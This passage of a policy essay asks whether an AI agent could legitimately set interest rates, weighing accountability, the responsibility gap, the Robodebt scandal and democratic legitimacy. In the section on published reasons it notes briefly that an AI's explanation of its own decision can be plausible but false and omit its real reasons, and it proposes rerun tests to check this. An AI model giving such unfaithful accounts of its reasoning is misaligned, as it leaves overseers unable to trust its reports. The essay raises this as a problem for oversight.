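Accountability includes giving reasons, answering questions and facing sanctions. The FOMC gives its reasons in a statement after each meeting. Its chair answers questions from reporters the same afternoon, and from committees of Congress twice a year. The main sanction is that the president can nominate someone else when the chair's four-year term ends. A decision-maker can do some of these things without the others. For example, a minister who publishes a report and then refuses all interviews has given reasons without answering questions.

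### Skingsley's argument

Cecilia Skingsley, a former Swedish central banker, headed the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements when it published a report on AI in June 2024. She could not see a future where an AI set interest rates, because "we like to hold humans accountable," according to *Central banks 'must prepare for profound impact of AI'* (Jones, 2024). In Bloomberg's *AI Is Challenge for Central Banks to Raise Their Game, BIS Says* (2024), which reports her remarks more fully, she stressed that an algorithm can't answer for its own actions, and mentioned replacing politicians, and possibly central bank governors, from time to time.

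She seems to reason that people must make important public decisions because someone must be answerable for them, and a machine cannot be.

Few people would dispute that someone should be answerable for government decisions, but governments already ensure this without having a person make every decision. For example, pensioners who think their automatic yearly rise is too small can complain to the legislators who passed the formula, or vote against them.

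Accountability includes both explaining decisions and facing sanctions for them, and the second is harder to apply to a machine. A language model can give reasons for an interest rate and answer follow-up questions for as long as people ask them. Dismissing a bad governor makes room for a better one, and a government could also replace a bad program, probably with less resistance. But the threat of dismissal also gives a governor a reason to be careful, which a program lacks because it has no salary or reputation to lose. People who have lost their jobs may also want somebody to blame, and few would find it satisfying to blame software.

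Skingsley's argument shows that a person must answer for interest rates, but not that a person must make each decision. An official could answer for adopting the program and leave the individual decisions to it. That official would have a reputation to lose, and voters could still replace the politicians who chose Milton.

This would be a much looser form of accountability than the present one. If Congress voted to adopt Milton and did not revisit the question for ten years, that single vote would cover 80 interest rate decisions. A law could tighten accountability by requiring a named official to report on Milton's record every year and either renew or withdraw its authority. The official would then be answerable for a recent choice, made with evidence of how Milton had performed.

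### The responsibility gap

It may be unfair to blame that official for a decision nobody could have predicted. The philosopher Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.

An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control and answers for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers. This arrangement does not fit a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and adjusts its own program to reduce waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The operator did not tell the lift to do this,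 and the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. Nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, and this is the responsibility gap.

A fixed formula such as the Taylor rule doesn't create this gap in responsibility, because anyone who adopts it knows in advance how it will respond and can fairly take the blame for the result. An official who approves an AI agent may not know how it will respond.

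One reply is that the official did control the decision to use an unpredictable system. If someone lends a car to an unlicensed friend who then crashes it, we still blame the lender, who had no control over the steering. Matthias accepts something close to this in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, but it may be the main one for public policy, since voters mostly want to know who put the system in charge and whether that person had good reason to trust it.

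The standard of control is also stricter than the one we apply to committees. When the FOMC votes 11 to 1, each member of the majority can truthfully say that the result would have been the same without them, but nobody accepts this as an excuse.

Matthias thought society would have to live with the gap because it could not do without learning machines. His examples include exploring planets and diagnosing cancer in places with no specialist, where he says it is no use asking for a human expert to check the machine. This part of his argument is weaker for interest rates, because people already set them and central banks employ hundreds of economists who could check a machine's work. But he also says people cannot supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over them. If Milton was adopted because it could take in more evidence than any committee, a committee would have trouble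 telling when Milton was wrong.

Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) replied that there are four gaps. One concerns blame. The others concern people's ability to explain their actions to each other, officials' ability to explain theirs to the public, and people's sense that it is their job to prevent harm. Closing one gap can leave the others open. For example, a law could settle who is to blame by making the Fed's chair responsible for everything Milton did, but it would not help the chair explain to Congress why Milton had raised the interest rate. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to aim for "meaningful human control", which means building the system and the organisation around it so that both respond to the reasons people care about.

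### What happens to central bankers who get it wrong

Human central bankers face only mild consequences for a bad interest rate decision, though Skingsley's argument depends on those consequences being real. Fed governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and the president can remove them only "for cause", which lawyers have generally taken to exclude policy disagreements. No president tried to remove one until August 2025, when President Trump moved to dismiss Lisa Cook. Even then, the stated ground was an allegation about her mortgage applications, which she denied, and the courts let her stay in office while the case went on.

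The president of the European Central Bank serves a single eight-year term and so does not have to seek reappointment. The European Parliament can question the president but cannot dismiss them. In New Zealand, a 1989 law allowed the government to dismiss the central bank's governor for missing the inflation target. Inflation rose above the target range in the mid-1990s, but the governor kept his job.

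The FOMC's slow response to the inflation of 2021 is a more recent test. Inflation was above 6% in May 2022, when the Senate confirmed the committee's chair, Jerome Powell, for a second term by 80 votes to 19. No member of the committee lost their position over the mistake.

These sanctions are weak on purpose. A president who could dismiss governors over interest rates could demand a cut before every election, as Nixon wanted from Burns. Central bank independence therefore limits accountability mostly to giving reasons and answering questions, which an AI agent could at least attempt. It clearly cannot bear the personal consequences of failure in the way a person can, but central bankers seldom bear them for their policy decisions.

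Officials do bear some of the consequences of their decisions. A hostile hearing is unpleasant, and economists still blame Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve chair from 1970 to 1978, for the inflation of that decade. Someone who expects to defend a decision in public, under their own name, probably takes more care over it, though it is hard to say how much.

### Published reasons and actual causes

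A senator who asks why the Fed raised its rate may want to know what caused the decision or what justifies it. If the Fed followed a fixed formula such as the Taylor rule, anyone could trace the increase entirely to inflation or the output gap. But the formula doesn't include a reason for giving each of them a weight of 0.5. Somebody chose those weights, and only a person can defend that choice to the senator.

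A committee's stated reasons are a less reliable guide to what caused its decision. The FOMC words its statement so that up to 12 voters can accept it, and they may have voted the same way for different reasons. The Fed publishes minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after about five years, but even a transcript records only what members chose to say. Matthias observes that we cannot look into other people's heads to see what they know and intend, so we invented examinations and psychological tests.

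AI agents have a similar problem. If Milton explained that it had raised the rate because wages were growing quickly, that explanation would be more text from the same system, and could be plausible but false. The BIS warned in its 2024 report that some AI models struggle to explain their decisions, according to FStech's *BIS warns AI should not take over from central banks*. Today's models explain themselves much more fluently, but their explanations can still leave out the real reasons for a decision.

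Researchers could at least test Milton's explanation by rerunning the decision a thousand times with the same evidence but a lower figure for wage growth. If Milton still raised the rate in nearly every run, wages were not the deciding factor. Nobody can rerun the FOMC's June meeting this way. To make such tests possible, the Fed would have to keep the exact version of the model and all the inputs it used, and let outsiders use them.

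The causes of an AI agent's decisions, then, could turn out to be easier to examine than those of a committee's. But people can hold a decision-maker to its published reasons even if those weren't the true causes. If the committee says it is keeping its rate high because wages are rising too fast, and wage growth then slows, a senator can ask why it has not cut the rate. The chair has to give an answer that fits the earlier one or admit to a change of mind. Milton could be consistent in this way too, but if its owners replaced the underlying model, the new version's reasons might differ from the old one's, and a person would again have to explain the change.

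### Whether a human signature is enough

Central banks currently respond to these concerns by letting AI assist while people keep the vote. Elisa Mustacchi argues in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (2026) that the vote comes too late to secure accountability, because "AI does not need to make a decision to influence one." A system that produces forecasts or picks out which risks deserve attention shapes the discussion before anyone votes.

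Suppose the ECB's machine-learning model has a fault that makes it overstate the threat of inflation. The staff warn the Governing Council, which raises its interest rate, and a recession follows. The council's members say that they relied on the staff, and the staff say that they relied on a model with a good record. Everyone knows that the council made the decision, but it is much harder to say who is responsible for the mistake. Mustacchi describes this as formal responsibility staying clear while substantive responsibility becomes hard to identify.

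To remedy this, she proposes that the bank record how AI contributed to each decision. The record should show what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overruled it, and who took responsibility for using it. The bank would not have to publish every technical detail. In the example, the record would show whether anybody had checked the model's alarming forecast against other evidence.

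Mustacchi gives no case where a central bank lost track of responsibility in this way, so the danger is still hypothetical. Staff forecasts, which rest partly on judgments that nobody writes down, have also shaped committees' decisions for decades. A good record of an AI system's role could be more complete than any existing record of the humans' role. But a senior economist who produced a bad forecast can come to a meeting and defend it.

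The evidence about oversight is better elsewhere in government. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that the policies are based on the assumption that people can do this job, while research suggests that they do it badly. People struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones and do not notice how an algorithm changes their decisions. The policies can then make a faulty algorithm look safe and shift the blame from the leaders who bought it to the front-line staff who are supposed to catch its errors.

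Some of this applies less to central banks. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. The FOMC makes eight decisions a year and has a large staff to help with each. But more time would not help members notice that a recommendation had influenced them. Training may not help either, since the radiologists who gained nothing overall from an accurate AI's assessments were also highly trained.

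Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to show evidence that any human oversight will work. The public could then review the justification and evidence. A central bank could produce some of this evidence through rehearsals in which staff sometimes gave the system a false inflation figure. If members of the rate-setting committee approved the resulting interest rates as readily as rates based on correct figures, that would suggest their oversight does little to catch the system's errors.

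Having a person sign off on an automated system's decisions can put the blame on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over it, and the system keeps its reputation.

Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A blockage stopped the flow of cooling water, and the automatic safety systems started as planned, but then a relief valve jammed open and the water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and its other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but it later emerged that filters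 had been clogging for weeks and that managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix them.

The operators did make serious mistakes, but they were relying on false information from instruments that other people had designed. The Fed chair would be in a similar position if Congress imposed Milton on the Fed and left the chair to sign the decisions and attend the hearings. That arrangement might suit the politicians who imposed it. But if the FOMC chose Milton itself, oversaw its testing and could reject its recommendations, it would be fair to blame the members for a bad result.

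### Who answered for Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much accountability people provide after an automated system does serious harm. From 2015 to 2019, it looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits because they had reported too little income. The benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office's figures covered whole years. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system therefore divided a person's annual income equally among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

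Suppose someone was unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of a year, correctly reported no income and received benefits. They then found a job and earned A$2,000 in each of the remaining 13. Their annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight they were unemployed. The system sent them a letter requesting proof that they had not. If they never received it, or could not find their old payslips, they got a demand for money they did not owe.

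The Kyabram Free Press reports that the scheme collected more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people and was linked to several suicides. The scheme stopped soon after the government's chief legal adviser found in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke social security law.

The system did exactly what its designers programmed it to do, so the failure was human, and Matthias's responsibility gap does not explain it. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had already advised in 2014 that income averaging might not be lawful. Several institutions spent years establishing who was responsible.

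In its July 2023 report, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by the ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*). It also found that Scott Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" about the scheme's legality. Morrison was minister for social services when the cabinet approved the scheme, and later became prime minister. He rejected the finding completely, according to The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception* (2023).

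The next year, the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reported that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. The four still in the public service received sanctions ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion. The law allowed no sanction for people who had left, though investigators thought some of them might otherwise have deserved dismissal. Two former heads of the department that ran the scheme were among those who could not be sanctioned. Austaxpolicy reports that they would have to disclose the finding only if they sought public service work within five years and were asked about it.

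Investigators repeatedly heard very senior officials blame their colleagues, their bosses and their junior staff. Many said they had been too busy to look closely at the scheme's risks. The taskforce replied that "delegating functions is not the same as delegating accountability". The same answer would apply to a central banker who delegated a forecast or an interest rate decision to a machine.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision. In March 2026 it found that two of them, both officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled another department in 2015 about whether the system would use averaging. In 2017, Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. The commission did not refer either for prosecution,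 explaining that key admissions they had made to it were inadmissible in a criminal court.

The Robodebt inquiry cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corruption. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that he failed to realise the advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments. This may well be fair to Morrison, but it shows how responsibility can pass from a minister to departments even when the minister has formally approved a scheme. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) quotes one woman who called the lack of criminal charges "grossly disappointing". The government had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning.

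The government paid far more than any official did. It cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share it and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total. Taxpayers bear that cost, so the payments compensate the victims without punishing anyone responsible.

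Supporters of human control can fairly point out that the inquiries worked because there were people to question. Witnesses had to explain what they had known in 2015, and their answers helped to expose the deception. But the Ombudsman had already questioned officials in early 2017, and their first response left out the 2014 legal advice. When they later supplied it, they falsely claimed that it concerned a different proposal. The Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating lawfully, and the system kept running for more than two years. It was much harder to find out what the officials knew than to check the averaging, which needed only a calculator.

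Holding someone to account for a bad interest rate would be even harder. Robodebt's victims could use payslips to show that a debt was false, and could sue the government for their money back. A builder who goes bankrupt because the central bank kept its rate too high has no document that proves the rate was wrong and no realistic claim for compensation. The builder has to rely on legislators to ask the right questions and on central bankers to answer them honestly.

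## Legitimacy: who may choose between inflation and jobs

Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions for others. Even if legislators asked the right questions and central bankers answered honestly, someone could still ask what gave the central bankers that right. Suppose an economist broke into the Fed's computers and replaced the committee's interest rate with a better one. She would have shown competence, and she could accept accountability by explaining herself in court and serving a prison sentence, but she would still have had no right to set the rate. The FOMC had that right in 2021, even though it kept its rate too low.

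In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) notes that "legitimacy" can mean either that people ought to accept a government's authority or that they do accept it. The EU budget experiment measured only perceived legitimacy, meaning what people believed. Engel also describes two possible sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from how decision-makers got their power, which in a democracy is from voters, while output legitimacy comes from solving problems. A machine that kept prices stable and unemployment low would have a good claim to output legitimacy, so the objection to it has to concern input legitimacy.

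### Why data cannot settle the choice

The loss function from earlier can be written in terms of how far inflation and unemployment miss their targets:

loss = (inflation miss)² + w × (unemployment miss)²

Suppose the targets are 2% inflation and 4% unemployment, and the central bank can choose between two interest rates. Option A, the higher rate, would lead to 3% inflation and 6% unemployment, missing the targets by 1 and 2 points. Option B, the lower rate, would lead to 4% inflation and 5% unemployment, missing them by 2 and 1 points. The loss is 1 + 4w for A and 4 + w for B. A is therefore better if w is below 1, and B is better if w is above 1.

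| Weight on jobs (w) | Loss from A | Loss from B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | A |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | B |

Two economists could agree on every forecast in this example and still recommend different rates, because they could disagree about how many jobs it is worth giving up for a point less inflation. Better data might show that option A would lead to fewer job losses than they thought, but it can't settle that disagreement. Even if a survey found the average citizen's w, someone would still have to decide to use the average rather than, for example, the views of the people most likely to lose their jobs.

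The formula also leaves out how a loss is shared. Unemployment of 6% could mean that every worker is out of work for about three weeks a year, or that 6% of workers have no job all year. The formula gives the same loss in both cases, but many people would think the second was worse.

### Who gains and who loses

A rise in interest rates moves money between people as well as slowing the economy. For each percentage point, a family with a $300,000 variable-rate mortgage pays about $3,000 more a year, and a retired couple with $300,000 in savings may earn up to $3,000 more. Bondholders see the value of their existing bonds fall. People who lose their jobs are hurt most. The American labour force has roughly 170 million people, so a one-point rise in the unemployment rate puts about 1.7 million more people out of work, while most other workers keep their jobs and benefit from steadier prices.

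Rate cuts also hurt some people. In his lecture *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, who held senior posts at the Bank of England until 2013, argued that elected politicians would have found it hard to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008. His reason was that it was unpopular with savers, who are especially likely to vote.

The issue is more serious for taxes and spending because deciding who pays and who receives is much of their purpose. A central banker can raise interest rates without aiming to help savers, but a finance minister who raises the tax on petrol instead of the tax on high incomes has chosen to make drivers pay. A program that wrote a budget would need a weight for the interests of every group, including pensioners, parents, the sick and future taxpayers, who cannot vote yet. Automatic pension rises avoid most of this difficulty because legislators chose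 the formula knowing whom it would benefit.

### The argument that only people may choose

SEACEN is a research and training centre for Asian central banks. Its course summary, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Monetary Policy* (2026), claims that AI "cannot navigate the political economy of distributional conflict". This claim about AI's ability looks doubtful, since a language model can easily explain the choice between two options. The argument from legitimacy would apply even if a machine understood the conflict better than anyone.

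The legitimacy argument starts from the fact that any choice about the relative weight given to inflation and jobs imposes losses on some people for the benefit of others. People who disagree with the choice can still accept it as binding if each had an equal say, directly or through representatives. A machine has no vote and represents nobody, so if it made the choice, people would have no say in a decision about their own losses.

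*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) defines an equal say strictly, as everyone having the same capacity to affect the outcome. On its view, democratic authorisation matters only because it equalises power, so good results cannot make up for the lack of it. The paper does not claim that democratic decisions are fairer or wiser.

German constitutional law has a similar requirement. Engel explains that an act of government should ideally rest on a decision of the legislature and come from an official whose appointment traces back to parliament. A machine setting interest rates under a statute would meet the first condition but not the second. But Engel also notes that traffic lights replaced policemen long ago. Few people think a traffic light has taken over anyone's authority, because officials decided where to put it and what it should do.

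### Letting legislators set the goal

Perhaps a rate-setting machine could work like the traffic light. Legislators would choose w, and the machine would find the interest rate with the lowest loss. Elected people would make the value judgment, and the machine would do the forecasting and arithmetic.

This reply uses terms from Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (1994). A central bank has goal independence if it can set the final goals of monetary policy, and instrument independence if it can choose how to pursue them. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because its contract with the government described its goals precisely. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate, as Friedman proposed, would have neither. Debelle and Fischer thought that in such cases a country needed "just a technical institute to implement the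 rule".

Debelle and Fischer argued that a central bank isolated from political pressure should not choose between deeper recessions and less stable inflation. Their evidence included the record of Germany's Bundesbank, which was very independent and highly credible in opposing inflation. In theory, this credibility should have let Germany reduce inflation with less lost output, because firms and workers would expect the bank to succeed. Debelle and Fischer compared how much output countries lost for each percentage point fall in inflation.

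| | Output lost, as % of a year's GDP | Fall in inflation, in points | Output lost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1980–1984 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Germany, 1981–1986 | 21.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

Germany lost about twice as much per point. Germans may have been willing to accept greater losses for stable prices than Americans were, but Debelle and Fischer saw no obvious reason for other countries to copy the Bundesbank's choice. Mishkin (2018), a former Fed governor, likewise told a symposium at Columbia University that in a democratic society someone other than the central bank should set the bank's goals if possible.

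If goals and instruments are separate, this reply is enough. Legislators would have to choose w, but a committee, a clerk or a machine could then set the interest rate.

### Weights chosen in the act of deciding

Legislatures seldom specify how to weigh an agency's goals against each other, and the Fed's mandate doesn't do so for inflation and jobs. Tucker's lecture gives similar examples from financial regulation, such as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which must protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition, with no weighting among the three.

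In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, Tucker writes that Congress has powerful incentives to delegate without setting clear goals. If w, the weight on unemployment, is 0.25, missing the unemployment target by two points is no worse than missing the inflation target by one. A legislator who voted for that number would have to defend it to people who had lost their jobs. Voting for both stable prices and maximum employment is much easier. *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book in The American Interest, says that handing the goals to an agency when they conflict "merely relocates" the problem.

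The agency then chooses the weights as it goes. Debelle and Fischer write that by 1991 the Bundesbank knew it faced rising inflation. It could have raised short-term interest rates to perhaps 15%, which would have prevented some of the inflation but reduced output. It chose to act more gradually. In the autumn of 1993, with Germany in recession, it could have cut rates quickly to help the recovery, but chose to bring inflation down sooner. Both decisions involved weighing inflation against output, and no statute specified the right weight.

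Even a law that specified w would leave other value judgments open. It might not set whether inflation should return to 2% in one year or three, though the faster course would put more people out of work in the meantime. Squaring the gaps in the loss function is also a value judgment. With an unemployment target of 4%, rates of 3% and 5% produce the same loss, but many people would welcome unemployment below the target if inflation stayed the same.

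This reply is a serious problem for the idea that goals and instruments are neatly separate, but it is not clearly a reason to prefer people to machines. An optimising program cannot run until somebody enters w, the time horizon and the shape of the loss function. If legislators refuse to choose the numbers, engineers will have to, and anyone who can read the program can see what they chose. A committee never has to state its weights, and its members may not agree on them.

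An AI agent with a mandate written in ordinary words would be more like the committee, because nobody would have entered numerical weights for inflation and jobs. An experiment by Engel and two colleagues suggests that the choice of AI model would matter. They gave four language models moral dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. All four were more willing than people to pull a lever to redirect a runaway trolley. Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant to push someone off a bridge or let a patient die who would otherwise have survived, while the other three were quite willing.

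The researchers then told the models which moral principle to follow. Google's Gemini changed its answers readily, Mistral's model changed them somewhat, and Meta's Llama hardly changed them. It was hard to get Claude to decide on utilitarian grounds, by comparing the number of lives saved. These models are now out of date, and trolley problems are very different from setting interest rates. But legislators who told an AI agent to use a w of 0.5 would need to check that it did. They could give it thousands of choices like the one between A and B and see whether its answer changed at the right value.

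Legislators could also vote on w every year, which would let them respond to unforeseen events. But they might then be tempted to raise the weight on jobs before an election, one of the dangers that central bank independence is meant to prevent.

### Tucker's test for unelected power

In *Unelected Power*, Tucker asks when a democracy may give decisions to officials whom voters cannot remove. He thinks expertise alone is not a sufficient reason, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. He sets three conditions for handing a policy to an independent agency. The table applies them to interest rates and to taxes and social security.

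| Tucker's condition | Interest rates | Taxes and social security |
|---|---|---|
| The public broadly agrees on the purpose | Yes, since few people want high and unstable inflation | No |
| Politicians would find it hard to keep their promises | Yes | Often |
| The agency makes no big choices about values or who gets what | Only if the legislature sets a clear goal | No |

Tucker gives taxes and social security as examples of policies that fail the third condition, which is a reason to keep budgets away from independent officials, whether human or machine. Interest rates are less clear-cut. They affect who gains and loses, but an agency can avoid making the biggest choices if the law gives it a specific objective that others can monitor. The Fed's mandate is doubtful by this standard because it sets two goals without specifying how to weigh them against each other.

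Tucker also says that once an agency has been given power, its policymakers should deliberate and then vote, with one vote each. This spreads power, shows the public where experts disagree, and helps stop any one member from substituting a personal goal for the legislature's. Milton would not meet this requirement if it were a single system. Running seven copies would not help much, since they would probably share the same faults. Seven systems from different developers might disagree in useful ways, but legislators would have to decide which ones got a vote.

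Another of Tucker's rules is that, in an emergency, an agency should consult elected politicians before doing something that it has the legal power to do but that the public and legislators never remotely contemplated. A law could require the same of Milton's owners, though it would have to specify how they would recognise such a case.

Tucker deliberately made these rules so strict that many existing institutions do not meet them. He calls central banking a third pillar of unelected power, alongside the courts and the military, and observes that "we cannot vote out our unelected governors". Friedman made a similar complaint about the Fed. Anyone who rejects Milton because voters did not elect it therefore has to explain why they accept the FOMC. Elected politicians choose the Fed's governors, but Congress could also pass a law authorising Milton. A vote by an elected legislature is at least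 as direct a link to the public as the appointment of an official for 14 years.

In the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bertsou and colleagues compare rule by experts with decisions by AI. Both promise efficient policies based on evidence, and both can shift decisions away from citizens and their representatives. But they think AI differs in that it can make decisions harder to understand and question. This is a difference of degree, and its size depends on the system. The public could understand the Taylor rule, for example, more easily than a committee's compromise.

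### A machine with the practical problems removed

A hypothetical machine without the usual faults, called Milton, can help test whether human rule has value in itself. Over twenty years, in good times and bad, Milton has produced lower losses from unemployment and unstable prices than a human committee would have. Parliament sets Milton's goals after public debate and can change them. Milton's owners publish its reasons and answer for its mistakes. Someone who still refuses to let Milton set the interest rate is willing to accept more unemployment or less stable prices so that people make the decision. Philosophers have offered several reasons that might justify this.

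#### Taking part and understanding

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher argues that citizens must be able to take part in public decisions and understand how they are made. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in decisions, not one in which computers seize power. He argues that the more a government relies on complex algorithms, the less its citizens can take part in its decisions or understand them, which threatens its legitimacy even if the results are good.

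Danaher modelled this on an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes are what make a government legitimate, and some people know better than others how to achieve them, those people apparently ought to rule. Estlund thinks legitimacy also requires that the public be able to understand the reasons for decisions. Danaher believes algorithms are even more likely than experts to fail this requirement.

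Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where a computer puts each item wherever there is free shelf space, so unrelated products end up side by side. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything unless the computer plots a route. Danaher thinks that when a government uses force, citizens need more than this level of understanding and should be able to examine and criticise the factors behind a decision. Knowing that Milton was minimising a loss function would not be enough; citizens would also need some idea of why an interest rate of 4.25% scored better than 4%.

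Having people review the system may not solve the problem, because it may be too complex for anyone to review properly. Even if specialists can review it, everyone else has to trust them, which brings back rule by experts. Danaher accepts that algorithms can make better predictions than experts and may reduce human bias, so he does not conclude that governments should get rid of them. He concludes, rather pessimistically, that governments may gain those benefits but lose public understanding and control.

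For interest rates, most of that loss has already happened. Few citizens could explain the Fed's forecasting models, and the public has no vote on the FOMC. Danaher answers that reliance on experts may be a compromise to overcome rather than preserve. That is consistent, but it makes his argument as much a criticism of central banks as of Milton, and it could even favour replacing the committee with a simple formula.

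Volkov (2025) questions the argument more directly in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of officials' obligations to the public and of the public's rights. Algorithms do not seem to have obligations in the same sense, so an opaque program may not wrong the public as a governor who hides her reasons would. However, the people who own and authorise the program do have obligations, so the public could still complain about them if they adopted Milton without being able to explain its decisions.

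In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that common ways of explaining algorithms to individuals can leave those individuals dependent on experts. She wants explanations that help the public scrutinise how the government uses its power. A published comparison of Milton's decisions under different values of w might serve that purpose better than a technical account of how it reached any one decision.

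There is also some doubt about how much people value taking part for its own sake. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which people, mostly students, earned money from a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax. The tax went to one or more of ten organisations, only some of which most participants would probably support. By default, a random draw picked the recipient, but participants could pay to switch to a system in which their votes counted. These systems included giving everything to the most popular organisation, splitting the money among the top three, and giving every organisation a share that rose with its votes.

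People were willing to pay more for systems that gave them more influence, and they paid their taxes more faithfully under those systems. Most also believed, correctly, that the organisations other people chose would be acceptable to them. Engel and his colleagues concluded that people had wanted influence mainly to direct the money where they wanted it to go. If so, a machine that reliably pursued the public's goals would give people most of what they want from a vote.

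#### Equality

Another reason to refuse is that being ruled by someone else's decision puts a person in an inferior position. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that power over others is in tension with relational equality, the ideal of a society whose members recognise each other as moral equals. On this view, sharing power through democratic institutions is part of being equal, not just a means to equality, so better policy from another source could not replace shared power.

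Voting also lets people see that they are equal. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers AI systems that would infer the public's wishes from what people say. An election counts each ballot once, and anyone can check the total. Nobody could verify that a language model had given each person's views the same weight, even if it had been told to. This is a good reason not to let a machine choose w by reading public opinion. It is a weaker objection to Milton in the imagined case, where parliament chooses w by a vote.

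Sparks and Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that equality can also be a reason for automation, because replacing officials' discretion with it could make people freer and more equal. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree when their choices depend on another person's uncontrolled will, even if that person is kind, as with a slave who has a gentle master. Officials with discretion have some of this power over citizens. A machine has no will of its own, nobody needs to flatter it, and it cannot be anyone's social superior.

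Their examples are decisions such as police searches and sentencing, in which an official applies the law to a particular person. The argument is weaker for interest rates, because a governor does not have any one citizen at her mercy. But it means that equality is not a general reason to prefer human officials, and in some cases is a reason to prefer machines.

One objection is that a machine may just carry out the will of whoever designed it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that this can be avoided if elected representatives adopt the system, citizens can contest its decisions and it relies only on considerations everyone can accept. Those conditions would be hard to meet with today's AI. Engel notes that private companies develop all the leading models, and that apart from France's Mistral the serious competitors are American or Chinese. If Sweden let an American company's model set its interest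 rate, Swedes might reasonably feel that they had lost power to foreigners.

Democracy cannot give everyone control either. Estlund doubts that any democratic arrangement can spare people from being ruled against their will. A voter who wants w to be 2 and loses to a majority that prefers 0.5 has to live with the majority's choice. She had an equal chance to affect that choice, and she would still have that chance if Milton then set the rate.

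#### Mutual recognition

A person may still want the decision to come from someone who could understand what it is like to live under it. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that AI decisions lack legitimacy partly because AI cannot take part in the public discourse through which a community works out what its laws mean. Today's models can exchange arguments, so the objection must be that they do so without being members of the community. Noema's *The Uncertain Future Of Human Equality* makes a similar point about equality, which it describes as a relationship among willing people who share motives and meanings. A machine that only performs the same actions is not taking part in that relationship.

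Sparks and Jayaram discuss a more precise version of this idea, that people could swap roles. A juror who convicts someone could one day be a defendant, which is partly why the verdict is a decision among equals. Milton could never lose its job because of a high interest rate, but central bankers seldom do either, and few of the people they put out of work will ever sit on the FOMC. Sparks and Jayaram add that being able to swap roles is not enough. A country that picked children at random to be rulers for life would not be a democracy, even though anyone might have been picked.

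Sparks and Jayaram find more promise in the fact that people can judge those who judge them. A citizen can resent a governor's decision, and the governor can feel the force of that resentment. Both are vulnerable in this relationship, even though the governor has more power. People can criticise a machine's decision, but it makes little sense to resent the machine. They would make an exception for a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, but they set that case aside as remote from their concerns. They argue that government by machine would lack something essential, as would a marriage in which the partners share every decision fairly but are indifferent to each other's blame.

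They are unsure whether a society needs this, since a society is not like a marriage. For interest rates, people could resent the legislators who chose w. That would arguably be fairer than resenting a governor who was following the law, but less satisfying if the harm came from a bad forecast and not from the goal.

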